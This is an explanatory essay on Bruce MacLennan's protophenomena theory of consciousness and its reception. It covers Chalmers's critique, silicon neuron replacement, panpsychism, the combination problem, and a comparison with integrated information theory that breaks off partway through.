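# How Bruce MacLennan's protophenomena theory of consciousness has been received and criticised

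## What MacLennan proposed about consciousness and robots

Bruce MacLennan, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, has been developing the protophenomena theory of conscious experience since the mid-1990s. He proposes that experience consists of a very large number of small elements, called protophenomena, each corresponding to activity at one physical site in the brain. The site might be a synapse (the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another) or the body of a nerve cell. What a person experiences at any moment depends on which protophenomena are active and how they affect one another. The theory is relevant to robots because their parts might have protophenomena too. MacLennan sets out what would have to be true for a robot to have experience, but he does not claim that robots meet these conditions and leaves the deciding facts to future research on the brain.

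### The hard problem and a parallel reduction

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers called the question of why and how experience accompanies physical processes the "hard problem". Other questions about the mind, such as how a brain tells red from green or guides a hand to a cup, are difficult in a more ordinary way, because researchers can answer them by tracing how nerve cells process signals. Yet it seems that all this processing could happen without any experience. MacLennan illustrates the point in *Robots React, but Can They Feel?* (2009) with the philosophers' "zombie", an imagined being that has normal behaviour and brain scans but feels nothing.

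MacLennan explains the difficulty at greater length in *Consciousness* (2007), an article in the journal *Synthesis Philosophica*. Scientists usually set aside the private part of an observation. Physicists, for example, ignored felt warmth, kept the thermometer reading, and could then explain temperature by the average energy of moving molecules. But in the study of consciousness, the felt warmth is what needs explaining. MacLennan concludes that nobody can reduce first-person experience to third-person facts, which anyone can check from outside. He calls the attempt a category mistake.

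He does think a narrower reduction is possible. Trained observers can divide experience into smaller parts of experience, while neuroscientists divide brain activity into smaller parts of activity. Researchers can then match the two sets of parts. The observers need training in phenomenology, the disciplined description of experience from within, and he borrows an example from its founder, Edmund Husserl. Someone watching a die turn might report black ellipses changing shape inside white parallelograms. That report misdescribes the experience, because the person sees a die, expects it to have a back and a certain weight, and perhaps thinks of gambling.

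Observers can divide experience by kind, separating sight from hearing, but MacLennan warns that this works only roughly, since some cells in the brain's auditory areas respond to visual stimuli and some in the visual areas respond to sounds. He finds dividing it into smaller parts more promising because the brain contains maps. In the visual areas, a cell's location corresponds to a location on the retina, and many cells in such a map do much the same job for different places. Visual experience also has parts, since a person can attend to the colour in one place or another. He therefore pairs the smallest parts of an experience with the smallest units of the brain's representation of it.

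### Protophenomena, activity sites and intensity

A protophenomenon is the smallest unit of experience, such as what would be left if the patch of red seen on the side of a ripe tomato were divided until no smaller piece of experience remained. MacLennan compares the simplest protophenomena to elementary sense data such as "red-here-now", and to pixels, though he adds in a note that the real units of vision are probably more complicated than pixels. Moods, intentions, memories and silent speech also have protophenomena.

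The place in the brain whose activity corresponds to this speck of red is its activity site. The speck's intensity is the degree to which it is present in consciousness, which for red can be thought of as brightness. MacLennan supposes that intensity matches some physical quantity at the site, such as the voltage across the cell's membrane or the flow of neurotransmitter (the chemical that carries signals across a synapse). He regards the activity and the speck of experience as two aspects of a single underlying reality, neither reducible to the other, and does not think that the activity causes the experience. This makes the theory a form of double-aspect monism.

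MacLennan estimates that one person's conscious state might comprise 10 to 100 billion protophenomena. This figure is a count of possible sites in the nervous system, and nobody has measured it in experience. It would also change with the choice of site. If the sites were patches of the brain's electromagnetic field, MacLennan calculates that there would be only hundreds of thousands or millions.

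A phenomenon, in MacLennan's usage, is anything that appears in consciousness, such as a perception, a memory or a mood. He writes that protophenomena are "not the same as little phenomena". The red of the tomato is a phenomenon, but one speck of that red normally is not, because a change in the speck alone would rarely affect what the person notices or does. A phenomenon typically requires millions of protophenomena whose intensities vary together. When they vary without coordination, they form only background noise. MacLennan compares them to air molecules, which are always moving but which people feel as a breeze only when they move the same way. He can therefore suppose that every neuron has activity sites without supposing that people are aware of everything their neurons do.

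If protophenomena are too small to notice, one may ask whether they exist. MacLennan treats them as theoretical entities, which scientists postulate to help explain things and keep as long as they prove fruitful. Atoms had that status in the nineteenth century. He also allows that protophenomena may make sense only for large masses of neural tissue, just as pressure is a real property of a roomful of air but means little for two molecules.

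### Where the redness comes from

MacLennan holds that nothing inside the speck of red makes it red. Individual protophenomena have only intensities, which are quantities, and they get their qualities from the way they depend on one another. His main reason is that neurons in the brain's visual areas are not essentially different from those in its auditory areas, and the areas differ in how their neurons connect to the senses and to each other. He infers that the difference between red and the note middle C also lies in connections.

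These connections between intensities are what he calls protophenomenal dependencies. He writes that differential equations could in principle describe them. In simplified notation, with pᵢ for the intensity of protophenomenon number i, the rule would have this form:

dpᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ; x₁, x₂, …, xₘ)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the intensity is changing. The p's on the right are the recent intensities of other protophenomena. MacLennan expects each protophenomenon to depend on thousands of others, possibly hundreds of thousands. The x's, which he calls extrinsic variables, are influences that are not part of experience, chiefly signals from the senses. Fᵢ is the function that gives the rate of change from the p's and x's.

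For the red speck, the p's would include the intensities of neighbouring specks of the tomato, and the x's would include signals arriving from the eye. Where one activity site affects another in the brain, the first site's protophenomenon affects the second's in experience. Because of the x's, nobody could predict a stream of experience from earlier experience alone. Learning changes the functions by altering the connections between sites, and it may tie a group of intensities together so closely that something a person never noticed before becomes a phenomenon. Alcohol also changes the dependencies temporarily, and a stroke may change them permanently.

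MacLennan does not write out the functions in the 2007 article. He refers to a 1996 technical report for the mathematics of one case, in which the activity sites are synapses.

MacLennan cites the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur's experiments on newborn ferrets as evidence that the quality of an experience depends on neural connections. Sur caused nerve fibres from the eyes to grow into the auditory cortex on one side of the brain, leaving the other side normal. The rewired auditory cortex developed maps like those of the visual cortex, and the ferrets' behaviour suggested that they were seeing with it. This is good evidence that connections shape what a piece of cortex does. Concluding that the ferrets had visual experiences there requires a further inference from their behaviour and physiology, and someone who takes zombies seriously would want a reason to make it.

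MacLennan uses the same idea to answer an old puzzle, whether one person might see red wherever another sees green without anyone finding out. He argues that the swap would be detectable because colours differ in how they relate to one another and to light and dark. Yellow is the brightest hue, so a person with yellow and blue exchanged would report that blue looked brightest. For red and green, he relies on the poet Goethe's study of colour, in which green is a simple intermediate between yellow and blue, while pure red comes from intensifying them. He adds that languages with few basic colour words tend to name red before green. The case of yellow and blue is more convincing, since colour researchers recognise the difference in brightness and a person could report it.

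### The argument about robots

The theory as described so far does not require an activity site to be alive. Whether a robot could have experience therefore depends on what its parts are like and how they work together. MacLennan makes the case in four steps.

1. Protophenomena depend on certain physical properties of activity sites, and nobody yet knows which properties these are.

2. A robot's parts may or may not share them. MacLennan explains this by comparison with liquidity. Water is liquid because of more basic properties of its molecules, such as their finite size and their attraction to one another at close range. Other substances with those properties can be liquid too, however unlike water they are in other respects. In the same way, a part made of some other material would have a protophenomenon if it had whatever property matters in neurons. If the property were an electrochemical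 process in the cell body, engineers might build a device that carries it out. If it belonged only to living cells, a robot without living cells would have no protophenomena at all.

3. If every physically realised information space is an activity site, then a robot's parts have protophenomena. An information space, roughly, is a set of distinguishable states, and a physical thing realises one when the differences between its states make a difference to what happens next. A channel in a cell membrane that can be open or shut is an example. Chalmers had suggested in 1996 that such spaces might link the physical world to experience, and MacLennan takes the suggestion over. The parts of a robot's brain "surely must" realise information spaces, he writes.

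4. If the robot is also organised to perform the functions of consciousness, it is likely to have experience. Protophenomena alone are not enough, since they must depend on one another in such a way that they form phenomena. The functions MacLennan has in mind include taking deliberate control when habits fail, bringing together information from memory and several senses, keeping track of one's own body as an object in the world, and knowing something about how one's own mind works.

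MacLennan asserts the conditional argument but not the supposition in step 3, that information spaces are activity sites. He describes that supposition as perhaps "the most intriguing and parsimonious possibility", and he says that nobody can settle the question about robots without better understanding how protophenomena relate to their sites. He also mentions, as speculation, a wider possibility he calls panprotophenomenalism, in which all fundamental physical processes have protophenomena although most things are not conscious.

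MacLennan gives little argument for step 4, the move from function to experience. In discussing information spaces, he says in a single sentence that conscious experience "would seem to be inevitable". In the conclusion he calls it "highly likely" and adds the requirement that the robot's internal states mean something to the robot itself, as a state representing a source of fuel would if the robot needed fuel to keep going. The rest of the theory suggests a reason for the step. Parts that work together to combine information must affect one another, so their protophenomena would also depend on one another. But they might not do so in the right way, and MacLennan admits that the structure needed is "very poorly understood".

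He gives two reasons for pursuing the question. First, people often ground rights in the capacity to suffer, so how people treat robots may come to depend on whether robots can suffer. Second, robots test how well people understand themselves, because anyone who cannot give a principled reason why a robot does or does not have experience has not yet explained human experience.

### The main statements of the theory

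MacLennan (1995) first presented the theory in *The investigation of consciousness through phenomenology and neuroscience*, a chapter in a conference volume edited by Joseph King and Karl Pribram. A year later MacLennan published an article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and Chalmers replied to it in 1997. A robotics paper followed in 2005, then the 2007 article, which treats robots in full, and the 2009 chapter on robot emotions.

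In 1995 MacLennan tied the intensity of each element to electrochemical activity in a synapse. By 2007 he considered the synapse one of several possible sites, and he wrote that he did not believe anyone could yet identify the actual sites.

MacLennan's later work on robots mostly applies the theory to feeling. A robot can act afraid, and the 2009 chapter asks under what conditions it would also feel fear. The answer again depends on open empirical questions about human consciousness. MacLennan does conclude firmly that a robot could not feel emotions without a rich representation of its own body and of the physical state of its internal processes. In *Ethical Treatment of Robots and the Hard Problem of Robot Emotions*, MacLennan (2014) argues that whether robots can suffer affects how people ought to treat them, and that robots able to share human feelings would be more likely to treat people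 well. He leaves open whether robots can feel, and proposes to study the question with the same combination of phenomenology and neuroscience.

In *Philosophia Naturalis Renovata* (2018), MacLennan called for a revived natural philosophy that would study sentience partly through first-person methods, which is consistent with his earlier work. A brief search found no later statement about protophenomena and no sign that he has changed his position on robots, but it could have missed either.

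## Chalmers's reply and the comparison with naturalistic dualism

The fullest known response to MacLennan's theory by a leading philosopher came from Chalmers. After Chalmers set out the hard problem in "Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness", the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, including MacLennan's 1996 article. Chalmers answered them all in "Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness" (1997). He gave most of the space to commentators who disagreed with him and commented only briefly on those who, like MacLennan, had proposals of their own. The passage on MacLennan is a few paragraphs long and friendly in tone, and in it Chalmers lists three questions that the theory would have to answer.

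### What Chalmers saw in the theory

Chalmers's own position, naturalistic dualism, holds that experience is a basic feature of the world, as space and time are, and that laws of nature connect it to physical processes. He compares the search for these laws to Newton's work on gravity. Newton found a simple law from which we can work out how long apples take to fall from various heights, rather than just listing the times in a table. People accept this as an explanation although he never said why gravity exists. Similarly, Chalmers thinks a theory of consciousness should use a few simple laws to derive which complicated brain states go with which complicated experiences, because a long list of these pairs would explain little.

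He discussed MacLennan alongside the psychologist Bernard Baars, who connects conscious experience with the brain's "global workspace", a mechanism that makes information widely available for speech, memory and action. Baars did not try to say why the two go together. Chalmers wrote that MacLennan was attempting this next step. Protophenomena suit the attempt because a law about one site and one element of experience could be far simpler than a law about a whole brain. Chalmers called the idea "particularly interesting" and thought it promised "considerable rewards" if someone could develop it further. He asked for an account of:

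- (a) exactly when a physical process has a protophenomenon;
- (b) which sort of protophenomenon it has, given the characteristics of the process;
- (c) how protophenomena combine into one unified experience.

Chalmers thought MacLennan had made a start on all three, and suspected that (c), a form of the combination problem, might prove the hardest. MacLennan's 2007 article does not list this reply among its references, but it discusses (a) and (b) at length, so readers can compare MacLennan's later views with what Chalmers wanted.

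### Which processes have protophenomena

As Chalmers understood the 1996 article, MacLennan's answer to (a) was that each activity site has one protophenomenon. Chalmers "would be surprised if things were so straightforward". He suggested that protophenomena might instead depend on informational states of the whole system that have no definite location. If, for instance, the brain stores the look of a face as a pattern across many thousands of cells, and no single cell holds any one piece of the face, then nobody could point to the site of a particular element of the experience.

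In 2007 MacLennan still paired each protophenomenon with one site, but he considered many more kinds of site. His working hypothesis placed the sites in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. He was following the neuroscientist Karl Pribram, who argued that consciousness accompanies the graded electrical activity in these branches, not the all-or-nothing firing of the cell. MacLennan also described a rival proposal by Norman Cook, who placed the site where firing begins. Several hundred thousand channels in the cell membrane open there at once, and for a moment the membrane no longer separates the fluid inside the cell from the fluid outside. A neuron that receives signals without firing would contribute to experience if Pribram is right, but not if Cook is.

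MacLennan's other candidates include patches of the brain's electromagnetic field and the information spaces that he took from Chalmers. The information spaces are only a partial concession to Chalmers's point about location, because MacLennan's examples, a membrane channel opening and a molecule binding to a receptor, each occur in one place.

Chalmers was also less confident in his idea about information than MacLennan's use of it might suggest. In the 1997 reply, Chalmers called it the most speculative part of his original paper and "more likely than not to be wrong". He worried, among other things, that information seems too abstract to figure in a basic law of nature. MacLennan's most favourable case for conscious robots relies on Chalmers's idea about information.

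MacLennan thinks experiments should settle what the sites are. His answer to (a) is so far incomplete, because he proposes one element per site but cannot yet say what counts as a site.

### What makes one protophenomenon differ from another

Chalmers found little in the 1996 article about (b), and asked what makes visual and auditory protophenomena different. By 2007 MacLennan had a much fuller answer, which traces qualia, the felt qualities of experience, to protophenomenal dependencies. He calls this "essentially a structuralist theory of qualia".

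MacLennan uses it to explain where people feel pain. Activity in one cell of the brain's body map feels like a pain in a finger, while activity in another feels like a pain in a toe, although both cells are in the head. He points out that cells close together in the map are more likely to be connected, and argues that this pattern of connections creates the space in which people feel their bodies and see objects around them.

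MacLennan also argues that one person could not hear as high what another hears as low, because people hear vibrations above about 100 per second as pitch, those below about 10 per second as rhythm, and those in between as a mixture of the two. Low notes therefore shade into rhythm, unlike high notes, so anyone whose pitches were reversed would have noticeably different experiences.

MacLennan does allow that sites using different neurotransmitters might have different kinds of intensity, which people would experience differently. In that case, the chemistry of a site, and not only its connections, would help explain the quality.

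MacLennan's main experimental evidence comes from Sur's rewired ferrets. The tests on them concerned functions, which belong to what Chalmers calls the "easy" problems, not the hard one. A ferret cannot report whether it experiences a light as a sight or a sound. The inference that an animal which uses its cortex for seeing also has visual experience is reasonable, but it assumes that experience follows function, which is the kind of claim the experiment was supposed to support.

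Another difficulty is that Sur's operation changed both the source of the signals and, later, the organisation of the cortex that received them. In MacLennan's terms, signals from the senses are extrinsic variables, not dependencies among protophenomena. Even if the ferrets had visual experiences, the experiment fits both his account and the view that the quality of an experience depends on which sense organ supplies the signals.

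Chalmers's other writing suggests a deeper objection to the structuralist answer. The philosopher E. J. Lowe had complained that information is the wrong concept for describing minds. Chalmers replied that experience shares a formal structure with information in the brain, but that it obviously has "phenomenal properties over and above these formal properties". He was defending his own view and did not mention MacLennan. Applied to MacLennan, the objection is that relations can pick out a quality without being all there is to it. We can use the link with rhythm to identify the low notes, but it does not follow that a low note's sound consists of that link and others like it.

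MacLennan has a partial defence, which is that he builds experience out of felt things rather than bare numbers. Intensity is itself felt, and he calls it "a sort of fundamental quale". But if intensity is the same in kind for every element, relations still have to supply everything that distinguishes red from middle C, and he has not shown that they can. The pitch and colour cases show only that differences in quality come with differences in structure. Chalmers could accept that, since he thinks laws of nature connect the two.

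### Dualism, monism and whether experience has effects

Chalmers and MacLennan also describe the theory differently. Chalmers called it "a property dualism similar to mine but with a neurodynamical flavor". A property dualist holds that a brain has both physical properties and experiential properties, and that the experiential ones cannot be reduced to the physical ones. MacLennan agrees that this reduction is impossible, but he calls his theory a double-aspect monism and, more exactly, an example of what Chalmers calls "type-F monism".

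The letter comes from a classification Chalmers used in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2003). A philosophy course page, *Consciousness in the Natural World*, distinguishes three of the positions. Type-D dualists deny that the physical world is causally closed. They think some physical events lack a complete physical cause, which leaves room for experience to affect the brain. Type-E dualists accept causal closure and conclude that experience has no effects. Type-F monists also accept it but say that experience does have effects.

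Type F avoids an apparent contradiction by using an idea that Chalmers takes from Bertrand Russell. Physicists describe things by what they do. To have mass, for example, is to resist acceleration in a certain way. This leaves open what the thing with mass is like in itself. If its inner nature is experience, or something simpler that makes up experience, then experience does the causing, even though physics fully describes the pattern of causes and effects without mentioning it.

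In 1997 Chalmers counted this Russellian view as a form of naturalistic dualism with "a deeper monism" underneath, and he wrote that the name did not matter much if the picture was clear. So his label and MacLennan's can both be right. But *Why I Am Not a Type-F Monist*, a Reducing Suffering essay last substantially updated in 2018 by a self-described non-expert, argues that type-F monism always turns out to be either property dualism or the view that nothing about consciousness needs explaining beyond its functions. MacLennan clearly rejects the second, so if this argument is right, Chalmers's label is the correct one.

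Whether experience has any effects matters more than the label. A woman who burns her hand may pull it back and say that it hurts. If the theory is a type-E dualism, her nerve cells account for the movement and the words, and the pain has no part in producing either. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism.

MacLennan acknowledges that if physics is causally complete, experience might seem to have no effects and his theory might seem unnecessary. He replies that a purely physical account does not deal with experience at all, so that "a substantial body of evidence remains unexplained". This is a good answer to the charge that the theory is unnecessary, but it does not show that experience has effects, because the woman's pain would need explaining even if it never moved her hand.

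The neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that mental units called psychons act on the brain. Chalmers observed that one could describe everything psychons do without mentioning that they are experiences, so giving them a causal role does not by itself give experience one. Chalmers was writing about others, but his point also applies to MacLennan's equations. MacLennan says that most protophenomena have "an active character", because the presence of one affects the presence of others. But if someone replaced each intensity in the equations with the matching voltage or chemical flow, the equations would predict the same changes.

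Chalmers's proposed solution is that the things that act as causes are entirely experiential, so that without the experience only an "empty place-marker" would remain. MacLennan can give the same answer, since he regards a protophenomenon and the activity at its site as two aspects of one reality.

Russell's idea is harder for MacLennan to use than for Chalmers, however, because it applies most naturally to the basic things in physics, such as particles. A synapse is not basic, and its ions and molecules account for what it does. If only synapses or cell bodies have protophenomena, the inner natures of the ions seem to do all the causing, which would leave the protophenomenon with no causal role unless it is somehow composed of those natures. MacLennan's claim to be a type-F monist is therefore stronger if his speculation about panprotophenomenalism is true.

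Chalmers would not treat a failure here as a refutation. He finds epiphenomenalism unattractive because it makes experience an extra attached to the physical world, but he sees no fatal flaw in it.

### Replacing neurons with silicon

The practical difference between the two theories is clearest in a thought experiment that Chalmers uses to defend his principle of organisational invariance. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that any two systems with the same functional organisation, described in enough detail to fix how they are disposed to behave, have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation, in his sense, consists of the number of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the way each part's state depends on the earlier states of the others and on signals from outside.

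Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a silicon chip that has the same electrical and chemical inputs and outputs. Then they replace the neuron next to it and connect the two chips directly. They continue until no neurons remain. His behaviour never changes, because every part does the same job as the part it replaced.

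Chalmers concludes that the final, all-silicon system most likely has the same experiences he does. If it had none, experience would have either vanished all at once or faded as the neurons were replaced. If it vanished all at once, swapping a single neuron would switch a whole field of experience on and off, and Chalmers knows of no basic law of nature with such a jump. If it faded, there would be someone halfway through, whom he names Joe, who says that the uniforms are bright red while experiencing only a pale pink. Joe would be rational and conscious, and his mind would function normally, yet he would be mistaken about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks this very implausible, though not impossible. He also gives a further argument, which he considers stronger, meant to show that the experiences could not change in kind either.

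The implications of MacLennan's theory for this case depend on what the activity sites are. Suppose first that a protophenomenon requires the electrochemical activity of a cell body, and that the chips work digitally. Each replacement then removes one protophenomenon. The chip still sends the same signals to its neighbours, so in the equation for a neighbouring protophenomenon, one of the p's (the intensities of other protophenomena) becomes an x (an influence from outside experience). The numbers and the behaviour stay the same, but the person has lost an element of experience and every dependency that involved it.

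Losing one element among billions would make no noticeable difference, so this version of the theory suggests that consciousness would fade rather than end suddenly. Halfway through, the person would have lost half the protophenomena but would still describe the uniforms as bright red. MacLennan would then have to accept that someone like Joe is possible. He does not discuss the case in the 2007 article, and Chalmers does not raise it in his reply.

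If information spaces are the sites, the chips would also have protophenomena. If these depended on one another as the old ones did, MacLennan's account of quality would lead to Chalmers's conclusion. But if the sites are individual membrane channels, one neuron contains a great many of them, and a chip could reproduce the neuron's signals through different internal steps. It might then have a different number of protophenomena with different dependencies. MacLennan might therefore require a closer match than Chalmers, who requires only enough detail to preserve behaviour.

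Neither theory implies that such chips can exist. Chalmers calls this an open empirical question in the 1997 reply, although he would bet on artificial neurons eventually. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen makes a related point in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, that the principle would still be true if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness needs.

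Mogensen also offers a reply to the argument itself. It relies on an assumption about the holistic structure of the neural activity behind consciousness, and he calls this reliance its greatest weakness. MacLennan's theory is holistic in one respect, since the quality of each element depends on thousands of others, but he has not used this to argue against Chalmers.

The silicon case also poses a problem for type-F monists. If the inner nature of matter makes up experience, changing the material might change the experience even when the organisation stays the same. *What Panpsychists Should Reject* argues that panpsychism and organisational invariance are incompatible. This problem affects MacLennan less than most, because his protophenomena have no qualities of their own that a new material could alter, but he still needs the new material to have protophenomena.

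MacLennan thinks trained observers could help by reporting whether large coordinated groups of protophenomena are present. Their reports would not help in the silicon case, because the chips preserve everything that leads to speech. A trained observer with a half-silicon brain would describe the red uniforms the same way whether or not the red had faded. Chalmers expected that most people would believe such an observer, and that after a few successful operations only a handful of philosophers would still have doubts.

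## Comparisons with panpsychism and integrated information theory

MacLennan speculates that all fundamental physical processes have protophenomena. This view, panprotophenomenalism, is his most liberal answer to the question of which things have them. He reasons that if Chalmers is right about information spaces, anything that realises one may have a protophenomenon. If the physicist John Wheeler was also right that every physical process is fundamentally an information process ("it from bit"), then even a change in a single particle may have one. MacLennan describes the view as the claim that "elementary subjectivity" accompanies physical processes.

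MacLennan distinguishes panprotophenomenalism from panpsychism, by which he means a view that would make computers, the earth or the whole universe conscious. The earth would be conscious only if its protophenomena acted together in a structured enough way to form phenomena, and panprotophenomenalism gives no reason to think they do.

### Is elementary subjectivity a kind of experience?

Philosophers usually define panpsychism more modestly. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers defines it as the view that fundamental physical entities, such as quarks and photons, have conscious experiences. A panpsychist in this sense can deny that the earth is conscious, just as someone can think that every player in a football team is conscious without thinking that the team is. MacLennan's denial that the earth is conscious is therefore compatible with panpsychism. Whether his view is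 a form of panpsychism depends on whether elementary subjectivity is a kind of experience.

If it is something less, the view is a form of panprotopsychism. Chalmers defines this as the view that fundamental things have special properties that are not themselves experiences but together make up experiences. He excludes ordinary materialism by requiring that these properties differ from the structural ones physicists describe, and that someone who knew all about them could in principle work out the resulting experiences by reasoning alone.

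MacLennan's "protophenomena" and Chalmers's "protophenomenal" are similar words with different meanings. Chalmers uses "protophenomenal" for properties that are not experiences, whereas MacLennan introduces protophenomena as the smallest parts of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Panpsychism* traces Chalmers's term to his 1996 book.

MacLennan writes that intensities, although abstract, "are experienced", which sounds like panpsychism. But he also says that protophenomena have no qualities of their own, and it is hard to say what an intensity of nothing in particular would be like. Chalmers raised a similar doubt in 1997 about another commentator's idea of a pure consciousness without qualities. He suspected that even an experience of a void would have "a certain voidish quality".

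Defining intensity as a degree of presence in consciousness raises a further difficulty. A speck of red in someone's visual field is present in that person's consciousness. If panprotophenomenalism is true, a particle in a stone also has a protophenomenon, but the stone has no consciousness for it to be present in. Either the particle has a tiny consciousness, which is panpsychism by the usual definition, or it has only something that would contribute to experience in a suitable brain, which is panprotopsychism. MacLennan does not choose between them, though panprotopsychism fits better with his insistence that protophenomena are not little phenomena. If only neurons have protophenomena, neither label applies, because both views concern fundamental things.

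The philosopher Sam Coleman defends panqualityism, a form of panprotopsychism on which the world consists ultimately of qualities. In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, Coleman (2016) suggests thinking of these as properties just like the redness or pain we experience, except that nobody experiences them. This is almost the reverse of MacLennan's view, in which the basic elements have subjectivity but no qualities. MacLennan must therefore explain how qualities such as red arise from elements that have none, whereas Coleman must explain how a subject arises from things that are not subjects.

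### The combination problem

Whichever label is right, MacLennan has to explain how billions of elements make one mind, which Chalmers suspected might be the hardest question for the theory. The psychologist William James gave the best-known statement of the problem. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence and standing them close together, and observed that however hard each man thought of his own word, nobody would be conscious of the whole sentence.

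Chalmers distinguishes several versions of the combination problem, and the main three concern subjects, qualities and structure. His paper does not discuss MacLennan, so applying these arguments to protophenomena goes beyond what he wrote.

The argument about subjects, which Chalmers bases on James and on the philosopher Philip Goff, runs as follows.

1. If human experience consists of the experiences of many tiny subjects, then the existence of those tiny subjects guarantees the existence of a further, human subject.
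2. The existence of some subjects never guarantees the existence of a further one.
3. So human experience does not consist of the experiences of tiny subjects.

The second premise rests on a conceivability argument. For any group of subjects, we can conceive of them existing with all their experiences while no other subject exists. If what we can conceive in this way is possible, the group's existence does not guarantee that any other subject exists. Chalmers points out that people who reject physicalism because zombies are conceivable are badly placed to object to this reasoning. MacLennan is slightly better placed to object, because he also argues separately that trying to reduce experience to physical facts is a category mistake.

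If protophenomena have no subjects of their own, the argument does not apply as it stands. MacLennan would instead have to explain how things that are not subjects can make a subject. Chalmers thinks this may be slightly easier, because people know so little about what protophenomenal properties would be like that they cannot be confident they can conceive of those properties existing without consciousness.

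The argument about qualities begins from the idea that the qualities of human experience are made of simpler qualities.

1. The qualities of human experience consist of the qualities of basic elements.
2. Basic elements have only a few qualities, because each must correspond to one of the few basic properties in physics.
3. Colours, sounds, smells and pains are too varied to consist of a few basic qualities.
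4. So the view that combines these commitments is false.

MacLennan derives qualities from dependencies between protophenomena instead of treating qualities as basic. This avoids a difficulty that Coleman takes from the Roman poet Lucretius. If the basic elements were red, it would be hard to see how they could also make up the smell of roses. Lucretius compares this to perfume-making, which needs an oil with as little smell as possible because any smell in the oil will taint the perfume. MacLennan's elements are like the odourless oil. But Coleman also considers the philosopher Herbert Feigl's suggestion that the basic qualities should be relatively "colorless", and doubts that such elements could produce vivid qualities at all. Coleman was not writing about MacLennan, but the doubt is at least as strong for elements that have only an intensity.

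Chalmers considers the argument about structure one of the more powerful. It consists of four claims that cannot all be true.

1. The structure of the smallest experiences matches the structure of the smallest physical things.
2. The smallest experiences combine to give human experience its structure.
3. The smallest physical things combine to give the brain its structure.
4. The structure of human experience does not match the structure of the brain.

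A person looking at a tomato experiences a smooth round patch of red, while their brain is a mass of cells exchanging chemicals. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that experience matches the structure of the information in the brain, not the layout of its matter. It is then hard to explain why experience should match the information and not the brain's other physical details.

MacLennan can reply along these lines, because on his theory the structure of experience comes from the connections between activity sites. The reply works fairly well if the sites are synapses or cell bodies, since these are the parts of the brain that carry information about the tomato. It works badly if every fundamental process is a site, because a single synapse contains a vast number of molecules affecting one another, and none of that activity seems to appear in experience. Panprotophenomenalism would help MacLennan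 explain how experience can have effects, but it would make this problem harder.

### Coherence and a shared point of view

MacLennan compares the mind to a chair to explain what unites protophenomena. A chair is one thing because its atoms hold together and so move together, and it needs no extra ingredient to unite them. He argues that a phenomenon is likewise just the coherent activity of a large number of protophenomena. The unity of the whole mind, in his view, consists in the dense network of dependencies among its protophenomena, and he sees no reason to add a separate subject to hold them together.

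William James argued that a sum of parts does not really exist except to an observer. He thought, for example, that water was just hydrogen and oxygen atoms in new positions. Chalmers replies that most philosophers accept that molecules exist whether or not anyone perceives them, and MacLennan can say the same about chairs and minds.

The chair analogy is less helpful with the argument about subjects. How the atoms hold together fully explains the chair's unity, but a similar account of a mind would still leave open why the red of the tomato and the sound of a voice appear together to one person. Suppose that James's twelve men could sense one another's effort and each adjusted his concentration in response, as the intensities in MacLennan's equations respond to one another. Their efforts would rise and fall together, but it would not follow that anyone was thinking the whole sentence. Coherence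 explains why the parts behave as one thing, but it does not seem enough to explain a shared point of view.

MacLennan's denial of a separate subject is a reasonable first step. Chalmers says that anyone who builds experience out of smaller elements must deny that subjects are basic, because a basic subject could not consist of anything else. But he adds that the problem then returns in another form. Experiences come in streams. The tomato a person sees and the voice they hear are in one stream, and a neighbour's headache is in another. MacLennan would still have to explain what puts two protophenomena in the same stream.

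MacLennan could say that the dependencies between protophenomena unite them into a single subject. Goff has proposed that a special relation, phenomenal bonding, joins small subjects into a larger one, and one candidate for this relation is being experienced together. If the dependencies were bonds of this kind, a densely connected brain would have a unified experience. Chalmers regards bonding as one of the more promising ideas, but sees a difficulty in linking it to causation. Because causal links run throughout the universe, the relation might join everything into one giant subject. If it did not carry over from one link to the next, there would instead be far too many small subjects. MacLennan therefore needs a way to specify the boundaries of a single mind.

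Chalmers concludes that no solution to the combination problem has yet gained much support. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici argues in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone* that other theories of mind face similar problems, such as explaining how experiences come to be unified. If she is right, the combination problem is not a special reason to reject MacLennan's theory, though he still needs to answer it.

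### How integrated information theory works

Integrated information theory (IIT), introduced by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in 2004, includes an exact rule for where one mind ends. MacLennan cites no work on IIT in his 2007 article. The comparisons below apply the two theories to the same cases and do not come from a published exchange between their supporters.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) present the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from what they call axioms, features they believe every experience must have, and illustrate them with someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body.

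- **Existence:** there is an experience.
- **Intrinsicality:** it exists for the person who has it.
- **Information:** it is this particular experience, with a wall that is white.
- **Integration:** it is one whole, so the person does not experience the left side of the room separately from the right.
- **Exclusion:** it has definite limits. It takes in the scene in front of the person, and not just the left half of it or the wall behind their head as well.
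- **Composition:** it has parts that stand in relations, such as the body lying on the bed.

They then turn each axiom into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. For integration, the requirement is that the system affects itself as a whole, in a way that its parts would not if they were separate. A quantity written φ (small phi) measures this. In simplified notation, for a system S:

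φ(S) = the minimum, over all cuts θ, of [I(S) − I(S cut by θ)]

I(S) is how much the system's present state determines about its previous and next states. A cut θ divides the system into parts and removes their influence on one another. The formula uses the cut that destroys the least information, because a system is only as unified as the weakest connection between its parts. Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Cutting the connections between them destroys information about what they will do next, so φ is above zero. If each switch copied only its own last position, the cut would change nothing and φ would be zero.

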